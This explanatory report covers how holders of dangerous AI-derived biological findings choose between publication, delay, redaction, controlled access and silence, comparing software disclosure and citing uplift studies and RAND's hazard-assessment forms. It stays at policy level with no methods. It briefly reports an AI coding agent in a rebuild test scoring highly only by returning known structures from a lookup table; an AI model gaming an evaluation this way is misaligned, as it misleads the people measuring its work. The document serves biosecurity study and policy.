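# Staged or withheld publication of dangerous biological methods found with AI

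## Dangerous biological findings from AI and the choices about releasing them

Biologists use AI systems to answer technical questions, design proteins and genomes, and plan experiments. A small part of what these systems produce could help someone start an epidemic or poison many people. In this report, an AI-derived finding is a biological result, design or procedure that an AI system produced or made possible. A company, university team or lone researcher that holds a dangerous AI-derived finding has to decide who gets to see it. They have roughly six options, which they can combine.

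| Option | What the public gets | What anyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything, usually with data and code | Nothing further |
| Delay | Nothing until a set date or event, then the result | Sometimes an early copy, for people who can prepare a defence |
| Redaction | The result without its hazardous details | Nothing further |
| Controlled access | Often a summary | The withheld part, for people whose identity and purpose the holder has checked |
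| Private notification | Nothing, at least at first | A warning to a government, a vaccine developer or a DNA manufacturer |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |

Staged publication means releasing a finding in steps, by audience, date or level of detail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed set of evidence rules for that field, includes graduated options of this kind. A research team can publish with the dangerous details removed, share the full material with vetted people who want to replicate the work, or announce that it is withholding something, explain why, and release it once the risk has fallen. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some of them worried that, without legal protection for people who disclose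 a risk, those who know about one may have strong reasons to suppress it.

Withholding research also has drawbacks. At a workshop on this subject, summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to H5N1 bird flu, which was then circulating in birds and cows. Gronvall said scientists know less about it than they could, partly because research on it has been so hard to do. Influenza was also the subject of the best-known publication dispute, in 2011 and 2012. But a holder who publishes too much usually cannot repair the damage, because biological hazards have no equivalent of a software patch.

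### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information lets someone cause harm. For example, a burglar could use knowledge of where a family hides its spare key. An *attention hazard* is the risk that talking about a danger draws malicious people to an idea they would have missed. For example, a headline saying that a town's parking meters are easy to cheat leads some readers to look for a way to do it, even though the headline doesn't explain how.

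"Dual use" used to describe technology with both civilian and military purposes. The preface to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) traces the change in meaning to a 2004 report, written after the 2001 anthrax attacks, which applied the term to anything in the life sciences with both beneficial and harmful uses. That covers much of biology, so officials and journals use a narrower category, *dual-use research of concern*, for life-science research whose results someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. A mild example is a study of why a crop disease spreads quickly between fields, which plant breeders need but a saboteur could exploit.

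*In silico* research is biology done on computers rather than in a laboratory, such as predicting the shape of an enzyme for washing powder. Much of it now relies on *biological design tools*, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or genomes.

### Texts and capabilities

Redacting a text has no effect on an AI system that can produce the same text again, so it matters a good deal whether the holder of a dangerous finding has the text or such a system.

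A language model's answer is text, whether it is an explanation, a plan, advice on a failed experiment or a complete laboratory procedure, so an editor can remove passages from it. A design tool's output is also text, since a protein or genome design is a string of letters or a file of coordinates. A benign example made news in August 2026. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* describes how researchers used Evo 2, a model that suggests genome designs, to make a virus that kills *E. coli*. The technique could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, but some scientists fear its misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that tests of designs from Evo 2 and its predecessor yielded 16 working viruses that kill bacteria. A team with a more dangerous design could describe the result and withhold the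 sequence.

The main finding of a safety test may itself be dangerous to publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied how well beginners do on computer-based biology problems with a language model's help, classed its own finding as a potential attention hazard because it reveals that an old barrier has weakened. The researchers published it anyway because concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards. AI companies face the same choice when they test their own models. They can redact the test questions and the models' answers, but they can't remove the attention hazard without removing the finding.

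A model released with its code and training data differs from a published finding because anyone who obtains it can generate new answers or designs, including ones the original holder never saw. Developers often decide whether to release a model by comparing it with what is already public. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological-weapons risk of the model Beam as "Limited" because Beam adds an immaterial amount to what open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) already offer. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but each open release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so many immaterial increases can add up to a large one.

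Much of the field has already chosen open release. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers shared it.

### What AI can do in biology in late 2026

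The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose models match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised troubleshooting questions, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. The largest measured *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available sources, is in computer-based work. Chan and colleagues reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet.

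Design tools are harder to place because "designing a virus" covers achievements of very different difficulty. Chan and colleagues set out the steps: predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a gene, generating a genome, building a viable organism, and building an organism with hazardous properties. Published work has produced viable viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would probably need several further traits at once, including the ability to replicate in people and spread between them. A novel sequence is not evidence of any of these traits. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the National Academies study on AI in the life sciences, told the Academies' 2025 workshop that the data needed to train a model for a task like making a highly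 transmissible virus were lacking. Stuart described AI designs as hypotheses on a computer that become a concern as biological agents only when someone physically makes them.

These tools have also required deep expertise to use, though that protection is weakening. RAND, a US research institute, warns that language-model agents that can run specialist software and databases may reduce the expertise a malicious user needs. Chan and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which a language model wrote scripts that correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

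### The dispute over laboratory skill

The danger of a digital finding depends on how hard the remaining laboratory work is. That work can require what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from practice and is hard to convey in written instructions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a direct, randomised test in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. One group used the internet alone, and the other used the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups, although the AI group did modestly better on intermediate steps.

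Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models caused a good part of the trouble. Many readers had taken the result as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting the planning step right. Only 12 finished the task, a success rate of 21%, which made the bench work look very hard. According to the notebooks, only 29 had worked from a plan that could succeed, which raises the success rate to 41%. That figure is best read as an upper limit, since the people who planned well may also have been the better experimenters. Still, the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

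Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. They and several of the reanalysts work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Other specialists are less alarmed. Gronvall told the 2025 workshop that gaps in knowledge limit anyone's ability to predict or produce a new lethal virus, and Stuart thought the tools' benefits outweighed their risks at that point. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

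Security officials and analysts tend to be concerned about AI's biological risks. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. They also report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which users' work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic read the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attack. Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned in October that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not occurred, according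 to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, thinks there is still time to build layered defences.

The International AI Safety Report describes "substantial uncertainty" about the overall effect. That is fair for the size of the risk, but its direction is clearer. The most reassuring trial tested models well over a year old, and its main reassuring finding weakened when re-examined. Someone deciding today about a finding that may circulate for decades shouldn't treat the difficulty of laboratory work as a fixed protection.

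### What AI changes about publication

*Quo Vadis?* (2026) leaves open whether scientists' long-standing ways of managing dangerous knowledge will still work when AI is capable and biological knowledge is widely accessible. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that the cost of generating one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physically testing it is not. Untested designs therefore accumulate, and much of the strain on existing practices comes from their number. Whoever holds them may have to decide whether to release thousands of candidates without knowing which ones work, and testing them to find out could itself be dangerous.

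*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agentic systems that generate ideas, run code and write up the results, and self-driving laboratories that choose and carry out physical experiments in a loop. Their speed makes the problem worse, because a hazardous result can exist, and be written into a draft paper, before any person has thought about it.

The people who hold these findings may also work without oversight from a journal editor or safety committee. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told the National Academies workshop about preparing a conference talk by using the company's AI model to design molecules resembling known toxic agents. Ekins had no training in dual-use questions and had not assessed the benefits and risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," Ekins said. Despite efforts to censor the resulting article, it went online by mistake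 and stayed openly available for a month. People who wanted help designing chemical weapons later contacted Ekins, who refused.

Journals handle dual-use cases one at a time, by consulting experts, and Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* told the same workshop that they have no good general solution. Researchers post many findings only on preprint servers, code repositories, model-sharing sites or blogs. The preprint server arXiv takes in about 20,000 papers a month without peer review. Its representative, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that copies and archives make anything posted there permanent, and that removing a paper can draw attention to it. Leaving a risky paper up may therefore sometimes be safer than removing it, so most of the useful decisions about release have to come before submission.

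AI can also recreate what someone has withheld. Some developers of biological tools publish a description but keep the code and trained model private, either to protect their commercial value or to limit misuse, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this withholding works. The study gave four AI coding agents the abstract or full text of a paper describing a tool, the tool's training data, one graphics processor and twelve hours, but no internet access. It then scored each rebuilt tool on one main measure from the original publication.

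For a closed-source molecular design tool, all four agents scored within about 1% of the original or higher, even when given only the abstract. For ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design tool, the best agent averaged 101% of the original score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper. The most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, was harder to match. One agent scored highly only by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, and another reached 60% at best, with designs that lacked a feature common in natural proteins. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average.

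The agents reproduced only selected functions, so these results don't show that AI can rebuild any withheld tool. The agents may also have remembered published code for the two open-source tools. This concern is weaker for the closed tool, whose code was never public, though the agents may have seen the paper about it. Because the agents received the original training data, the experiment is much less relevant to withholding data than to withholding code and trained models. Stuart doubted that withholding data would stop a determined actor either, since they could retrain a model on a different data set, while legitimate users would be left with a less useful tool.

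## Why a published biological hazard cannot be patched

Computer security researchers also find things that criminals could use, and they have a settled procedure for handling them, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public, who are told once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Some biosecurity specialists have borrowed this procedure. It suits certain flaws in biological defences and in AI models, but it works poorly for facts about how living things work.

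### How coordinated disclosure works

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows these steps:

1. The team sends the software's maker a private report with full technical details.
2. The maker has 90 days to release a fix. The team may wait up to 14 days longer if the maker commits to releasing one in that time.
3. If the fix arrives in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after its release, which gives users time to install it.
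4. If no fix arrives, the team publishes the details when the deadline passes.

Software makers commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, for example, lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may publish 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists (Millett, 2024, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*).

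Publishing on a deadline makes sense if a fix is possible and publicity speeds it up. Both conditions are largely met in software. By July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a fix, so software makers had met the deadline for 95.5%. Before the team used deadlines, its researchers had let makers set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

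*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a software flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate publication led vendors to release fixes almost 29 days sooner.

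According to Google Project Zero, publishing a software flaw before it is fixed is less dangerous than it sounds. A typical report covers one part of an attack, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do, and anyone skilled enough to do it could usually find another flaw to use instead. The vendor also normally releases a fix soon after missing the disclosure deadline. A biological finding may likewise be just one part of what an attacker needs, but its publisher can't count on a remedy a few weeks later.

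Software patching also has problems. Willis (2025), describing Project Zero's latest policy trial, identifies a "patch gap" in which a chipmaker may have fixed a flaw but phone makers that use the chip have not yet passed the fix on to their customers. AI adds to the repair work by finding flaws faster. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, report that Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release while about 50 partners used it to look for flaws. The partners found more than 10,000 serious ones, and somebody has to check and repair each one. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, relays cybersecurity specialist Melissa Hathaway's call for governments and companies to coordinate repairs on a large scale and invest in automating them.

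### Which findings have a fix

| What the finding concerns | Does a fix exist? | Would publicity speed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a defence, such as synthesis screening | Usually, though some gaps may stay open | Sometimes, if the companies have the staff and money to respond |
| A weakness in an AI model that its developer hosts | Usually, because the developer controls the only copy | Probably |
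| The same weakness in copies that people have downloaded | Not for copies already in circulation | No |
| A fact about biology | Often no, or only partial countermeasures after years of work | Sometimes, by drawing in more researchers |

Synthesis screening is how makers of DNA and RNA check their customers and orders. The tools are mostly software, and a limited number of companies supply most synthetic genes, so a correction can reach much of the industry quickly. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company and its partners treated one set of screening flaws much like a software flaw. They worked on patches in confidence for ten months and published only after the patches were widely adopted.

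Millett, who works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is wary of deadlines even for screening. A deadline may be useful for an ordinary bug in the screening software, but a flaw that lets someone obtain dangerous DNA may take longer to fix than software deadlines allow, or may have no patch. Sometimes it isn't clear that there is a bug. If a company's tool approves an order for a potentially hazardous gene that no regulation controls, the gap is in the regulations, and a programmer can't close it.

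A deadline may also achieve less here, because developers of screening tools often have many orders of magnitude fewer resources than large software companies and may be unable to fix a flaw quickly even if they are willing. Fixes are easy to distribute now because the industry is small, but that may change. If laboratories buy their own desktop DNA printers, a fix will have to reach many scattered machines.

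It is also harder to confirm that a biological flaw is real. A software researcher can write a harmless program that demonstrates a flaw. Millett advises against the biological equivalent, because making the material could create the hazard that screening is meant to prevent, and could be a crime. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience likewise told the National Academies workshop that nobody can make AI-designed proteins in a laboratory just to see whether they would be good weapons. Twist started with a standard cybersecurity method for rating flaws, which Diggans called a helpful foundation that did not fully capture the risks of computational biology.

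A weakness in a hosted AI model, which people use over the internet while the developer keeps the model's files, is closer to the software case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a fix to a website can take effect immediately because nobody has to install anything. If a researcher finds a way to get hazardous biological answers from a hosted model, the developer can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it for everyone at once. The fix may be incomplete, since a filter that blocks one way of asking may miss another, but a deadline gives the developer a reason to start on a fix that can be improved later.

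Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can no longer fix every copy. It can publish a safer version, but people who already have the old one don't have to switch. Most users of ordinary software want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk, but the person who would have to patch a model that gives dangerous biological help may be planning to misuse it. Publishing a method for getting that help from a released model therefore exposes the public to a weakness that the developer can't remove from existing copies.

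A biological weakness is even harder to fix. Suppose an AI system reveals that an existing vaccine would fail against an altered form of a disease. No company made the flaw or can update everyone's immune system, and, as Millett puts it, people can't choose a different operating system. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. Where a vaccine or treatment is possible, someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute it. Tomašev and colleagues note that a new drug molecule proposed by an AI system may still need a decade of clinical testing, partly because trials depend on a limited supply of human volunteers.

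Emergencies can greatly shorten vaccine development. COVID-19 vaccines reached the public within about a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But that virus was already spreading, so publishing the genome gave defenders what they needed without adding much to the danger. The same reasoning does not apply to a finding that describes something that does not yet exist.

Trump and colleagues would end a biological embargo when specified work is complete, such as an updated screening rule or a validated diagnostic test, rather than on a fixed date. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel for AI developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days useful for software but "a poor proxy for biological readiness".

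Even announcing that a problem exists carries a different risk in biology than in software. Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of naming the affected product about a week after each private report, without technical details. Willis argues that this doesn't really help attackers, because everybody knows that complex software has flaws. In biology, the equivalent would be announcing that a respected laboratory has found a way to make a familiar disease much worse, which could be an attention hazard.

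### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford, wrote their paper after a dispute about publishing AI systems. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Many critics also borrowed from that field, arguing that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the actual model. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that such arguments often hold for software flaws but that nobody should assume they hold in other fields.

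They propose asking instead how much publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge or would soon discover it. They also gain little if they can't understand it or would still need a lot of money, equipment and other knowledge to use it. Defenders gain more if they learn something new from the publication and it brings more people to work on a solution. Their gain also depends on whether an effective solution is possible and how much spreading that solution would cost.

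Software makers can often write a patch in weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically over the internet. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge is no help to someone building a bunker. For pathogens, the danger varies. Publishing how to make one is most dangerous when a vaccine or treatment is unlikely, and the case for publishing is stronger if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time.

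Publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to use a finding but not to have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Lewis, Millett and colleagues had made a related point about biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). If the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, hiding an easy discovery achieves little, because those groups probably know it already. But if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never make even an easy discovery alone.

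AI lowers both the skill needed to use a dangerous finding and the skill needed to discover it. If it makes findings easier to use without making them much easier to discover, more people will be able to use a published method they could not have found themselves, and publication becomes more dangerous. If discovery gets easier faster than use does, fewer people will be in that position, and secrecy loses much of its value. Current evidence leans towards the second case, since novices have gained far more from AI on computer-based problems than at the laboratory bench. Better laboratory help from newer models, or more capable laboratory robots, could reverse that.

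A common defence of publishing is that another group will publish the same result soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible, because ten laboratories that each expect the other nine to publish may all publish, even though all ten would have preferred restraint. But the rule doesn't work for discoveries that attackers could make themselves, because the field's restraint wouldn't stop a hostile government's laboratory from looking for them. Shevlane and Dafoe count those discoveries separately.

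Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They considered only security, not benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. Someone deciding whether to publish a biological method could accept their analysis, find that the paper would help attackers somewhat more than defenders, and still reasonably publish it because it would save many lives in ordinary medicine.

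Tomašev and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI systems that do research largely on their own. They think the benefits of openness may not outweigh the dangers for biological risks, and that fast, automated discovery could make the spread of dangerous knowledge irreversible. They also acknowledge the counterarguments that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access to capable AI could speed the discovery of countermeasures.

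The opposing case supports sharing tools better than it supports publishing particular hazards. Someone can want vaccine researchers everywhere to have powerful AI and still withhold one result that the AI produced. Tomašev and colleagues themselves also describe a bottleneck that weakens the case, since producing ideas faster does little to shorten clinical trials.

### How much time withholding buys

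A simple model helps to compare secrecy with publication. All the numbers in it are assumptions for illustration, not estimates for any real finding.

Suppose that a countermeasure will be ready after T years, and that while the holder keeps quiet, someone else has a steady chance of rediscovering the finding, at a rate of r per year. If r is 0.1, rediscovery takes ten years on average. If r is 1, it takes one year. The chance that nobody has rediscovered the finding by time t is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over every moment from now until the countermeasure arrives gives the average number of years that withholding buys:

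years bought = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The table compares a 90-day software fix with a countermeasure that takes five years and with a hazard that never gets one.

| Rediscovery rate per year | 90-day software fix | Five-year countermeasure | No countermeasure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 days | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 85 days | 1.8 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 80 days | 1.0 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 71 days | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

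A software flaw can be worth keeping secret even if others may soon rediscover it, because the secret only has to last until a patch is ready. At a rate of one rediscovery a year, the flaw stays secret for an average of 80 of the 90 days allowed for a patch. At the same rate, a biological method stays secret for an average of only one of the five years the countermeasure takes.

Withholding a finding also deprives defenders of information that could help them develop a countermeasure sooner. People are exposed while the finding is available to others and no countermeasure exists. Suppose a countermeasure would take T years to develop without publication. Publishing today exposes people for T years, minus the years publication takes off development. Withholding exposes them for T years, minus the years it delays others' access to the finding. So withholding reduces exposure only if that delay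 is longer than the time publication would take off development.

With a five-year countermeasure and a rediscovery rate of 0.1, publication would be the better choice only if it saved more than 3.9 years, so researchers would have to finish five years of work in about 13 months. With a rate of 1, saving a little over a year would be enough, which is much more plausible if publication brings in many new research teams.

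AI probably raises the rediscovery rate. Coding agents have already matched one closed-source design tool, and similar systems could find a withheld result while looking for something else. AI may also shorten the work on countermeasures, but by less, because trials and manufacturing take time. If AI raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per year and cuts the time to a countermeasure from five years to four, withholding delays exposure by an average of 1.7 years instead of 3.9. Average exposure under withholding rises from 1.1 years to 2.3, even though the countermeasure arrives sooner.

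A high rediscovery rate weakens the case for secrecy, but it doesn't make publication safe. At a rate of 1, people are exposed for about four years if the holder keeps the method secret and as many as five if the holder publishes it. Developing countermeasures faster would reduce exposure more than choosing between secrecy and publication. Cutting development from five years to three would reduce exposure under secrecy from 4.0 years to 2.0.

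If no countermeasure is possible, publication has nothing to speed up. Withholding is then better by this measure, but it only postpones the exposure, by ten years on average at a rate of 0.1 and by one year at a rate of 1. After that, people remain exposed indefinitely. A holder should not confuse this with a case where no countermeasure exists because nobody knows it is needed. The model's five-year wait for a countermeasure applies only if someone is developing one. If publication would produce a vaccine in eight years but nobody would start work under total silence, then silence leads to a danger with no end, rather than the eight dangerous years that would follow publication. Telling a few capable vaccine developers in private can start the work without exposing everyone.

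The model understates the benefit of withholding because it treats any rediscovery as if it were as bad as publication, although the person who rediscovers a hazard may be a responsible scientist who also keeps quiet. It also uses one rate of rediscovery for everybody, when a government weapons programme might rediscover in months something that an untrained individual would never find. Finally, it leaves out leaks, which make withholding less useful. If a secret has the same chance of leaking as of being rediscovered, 0.1 a year each, the combined rate is 0.2 and withholding gains 3.2 years instead of 3.9.

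The rate of rediscovery depends partly on whether other scientists choose to publish the same thing. If they all withhold it, the rate falls and everyone's secrets last longer. A laboratory that publishes because rediscovery seems likely adds to what everyone can build on, and so makes the next laboratory's findings more likely to be rediscovered.

### Silence can be reversed, up to a point

At the National Academies workshop, one participant described "a fundamental asymmetry" in that researchers can reconsider a decision to withhold a finding next month or next year, but can never undo its open release. Most participants agreed that open sharing is effectively irreversible. Some worried especially about code repositories, where people copy and adapt programs and share their own versions, so withdrawing the original has little effect.

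The argument is strongest when the holder is unsure how dangerous a finding is, which will often be true of untested AI designs. Waiting lets the holder learn more and still choose either to publish or to withhold. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a serious hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. For the same reason, they think information about the size of a hazard is very valuable.

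This argument supports withholding a method at first, but it is much less useful for deciding how long to continue. One problem is that the decision to withhold can be reconsidered only while the method is still secret. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even organisations that a flaw affects, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A biological embargo would need to last longer and often include more people. As Trump and colleagues point out, the relevant experts work in universities, hospitals, public health laboratories, DNA companies and surveillance networks around the world.

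Defensive work can give a secret away. Attackers study software patches to work out which flaws they fix, and quickly recover the full details even when the maker and the researcher try to hide them. Biological defences could reveal hazards in a similar way. If governments suddenly ordered a vaccine against an obscure disease, or DNA companies began refusing a previously ordinary sequence, an attentive outsider might guess why. Trying to suppress a result late is also risky. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument about whether it should have come out draws attention to it and shows malicious people which approaches experts fear most.

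Delay also does harm that no later decision can reverse. A holder who releases a finding after three years can't recover the vaccine research lost in that time, or go back and treat the people who fell ill. Natural outbreaks make this especially serious. In discussing H5N1 bird flu research, Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking of nature as one of the bad actors, because less disclosure makes deliberate misuse harder but also keeps knowledge from the people who monitor and control the natural virus.

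Secrecy can prolong a false alarm. In 2013, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This limited who could work on an antitoxin. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

A withheld biological result may also stay withheld because nobody has the job of reviewing it, whereas a software disclosure deadline forces a decision on a known date. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested that rules for restricting research could also cover how to release it later. Trump and colleagues want anyone who starts an embargo to write down what triggered it, what evidence would justify ending it, and who has the authority to decide. They also warn that without outside checks, a developer could use a safety embargo to protect its commercial position.

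Most biological defences are partial, and many need some of the information that the holder of a hazardous finding wants to withhold. A company screening DNA orders has to know what to look for. A team developing a diagnostic test has to know which feature of a pathogen to detect, and a vaccine team has to know what the vaccine should protect against. They don't all need the same details, and a screening company can recognise a dangerous sequence without instructions for using it. Other defences need almost nothing from the holder. Better ventilation and protective masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, and engineers can improve both without seeing the finding.

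## Recognising and grading a dangerous finding

Before a holder can decide whether to publish, redact or withhold a finding, someone has to recognise that it may be dangerous and judge how dangerous it is. RAND has published a procedure for making these assessments. It works well for getting researchers to think about misuse early and write down their reasons. Its final grade is less reliable, because it groups very different risks into a few categories and specialists who assess the same project often disagree.

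### Noticing a possible hazard

Institutions have often used lists to identify hazards. The US government's now-rescinded policy on dual-use research named particular pathogens and toxins, and kinds of experimental outcome such as making a disease spread more easily. A list is easy to follow, but it covers only what its writers foresaw. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend judging AI models by what they can do rather than by which pathogens they deal with. Modern biotechnology uses parts of one organism to give new traits to another, so a dangerous design need not belong to any listed species. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to physical organisms. In AI models, they would look first for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, since a disease that spreads between people can do far more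 harm than a toxin.

Existing checks can also miss work done entirely on computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wrote its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) for research funders. It starts with the question of whether a project is entirely in silico. If it is, funders have to use other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its instructions for such work.

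AI can help search for dangerous findings. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over 52,713 papers posted on the biology preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, which kept 2,361. The language model GPT-4.1 then graded the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, and 232 papers averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the other filtered papers are similar, about 550 papers would reach that level, or 1% of the original 52,713. That is roughly five a week, which a small team of human reviewers could read.

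The grades were not very reliable. GPT-4.1 graded each paper three times, and Sharma and colleagues measured the agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Without a large-scale check by human experts, nobody knows which model was more accurate. Neither model was given the methods sections or computer code, where most of the usable detail would be. A screen like this can suggest which papers a person should read, but it can't grade them reliably.

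### RAND's two forms

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND's Meselson Center developed for its own research. The team based the procedure's questions on a literature search and consultations with RAND experts, then tested them in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects. The procedure covers only information, so a laboratory that also handles dangerous materials would need additional procedures. It deliberately extends beyond official pathogen lists to newer areas, including AI in biology.

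| When | What the research team does | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project, with the proposal | Fills in a first form of 10 questions | Under 30 minutes |
| Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint | Fills in a second form of 16 questions | About an hour |
| At the end, before publication | Repeats both forms | Less, because many answers carry over |

The team first states whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or amplify an existing one. If the answer is "no", the team has little more to write at that stage. If it is "yes" or "maybe", the team describes the worrying information, the harm it could do, who could exploit it and how severe the result might be. The team also proposes ways to reduce the risk and explains how it plans to share its results. Separate questions cover benefits,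 including any that the world would lose if the team dropped the project or restricted its results.

The quick exit saves time for most harmless projects, but it relies on researchers to suspect that their own work could be dangerous. Ekins, the drug-discovery executive whose AI model designed toxic molecules, might well have answered "no". RAND partly addresses this by having the organisation's leaders sign off on that answer too.

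The team should know more about what it is producing by the time it fills in the second form, so it describes the hazards again in more detail and estimates the likelihood of four risks. Six further questions cover what Atanda and colleagues call consequence management, such as how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace who was responsible. Few biologists are experts in these things, so the team may answer "I don't know", and the organisation's leaders are supposed to examine this part of the form more closely.

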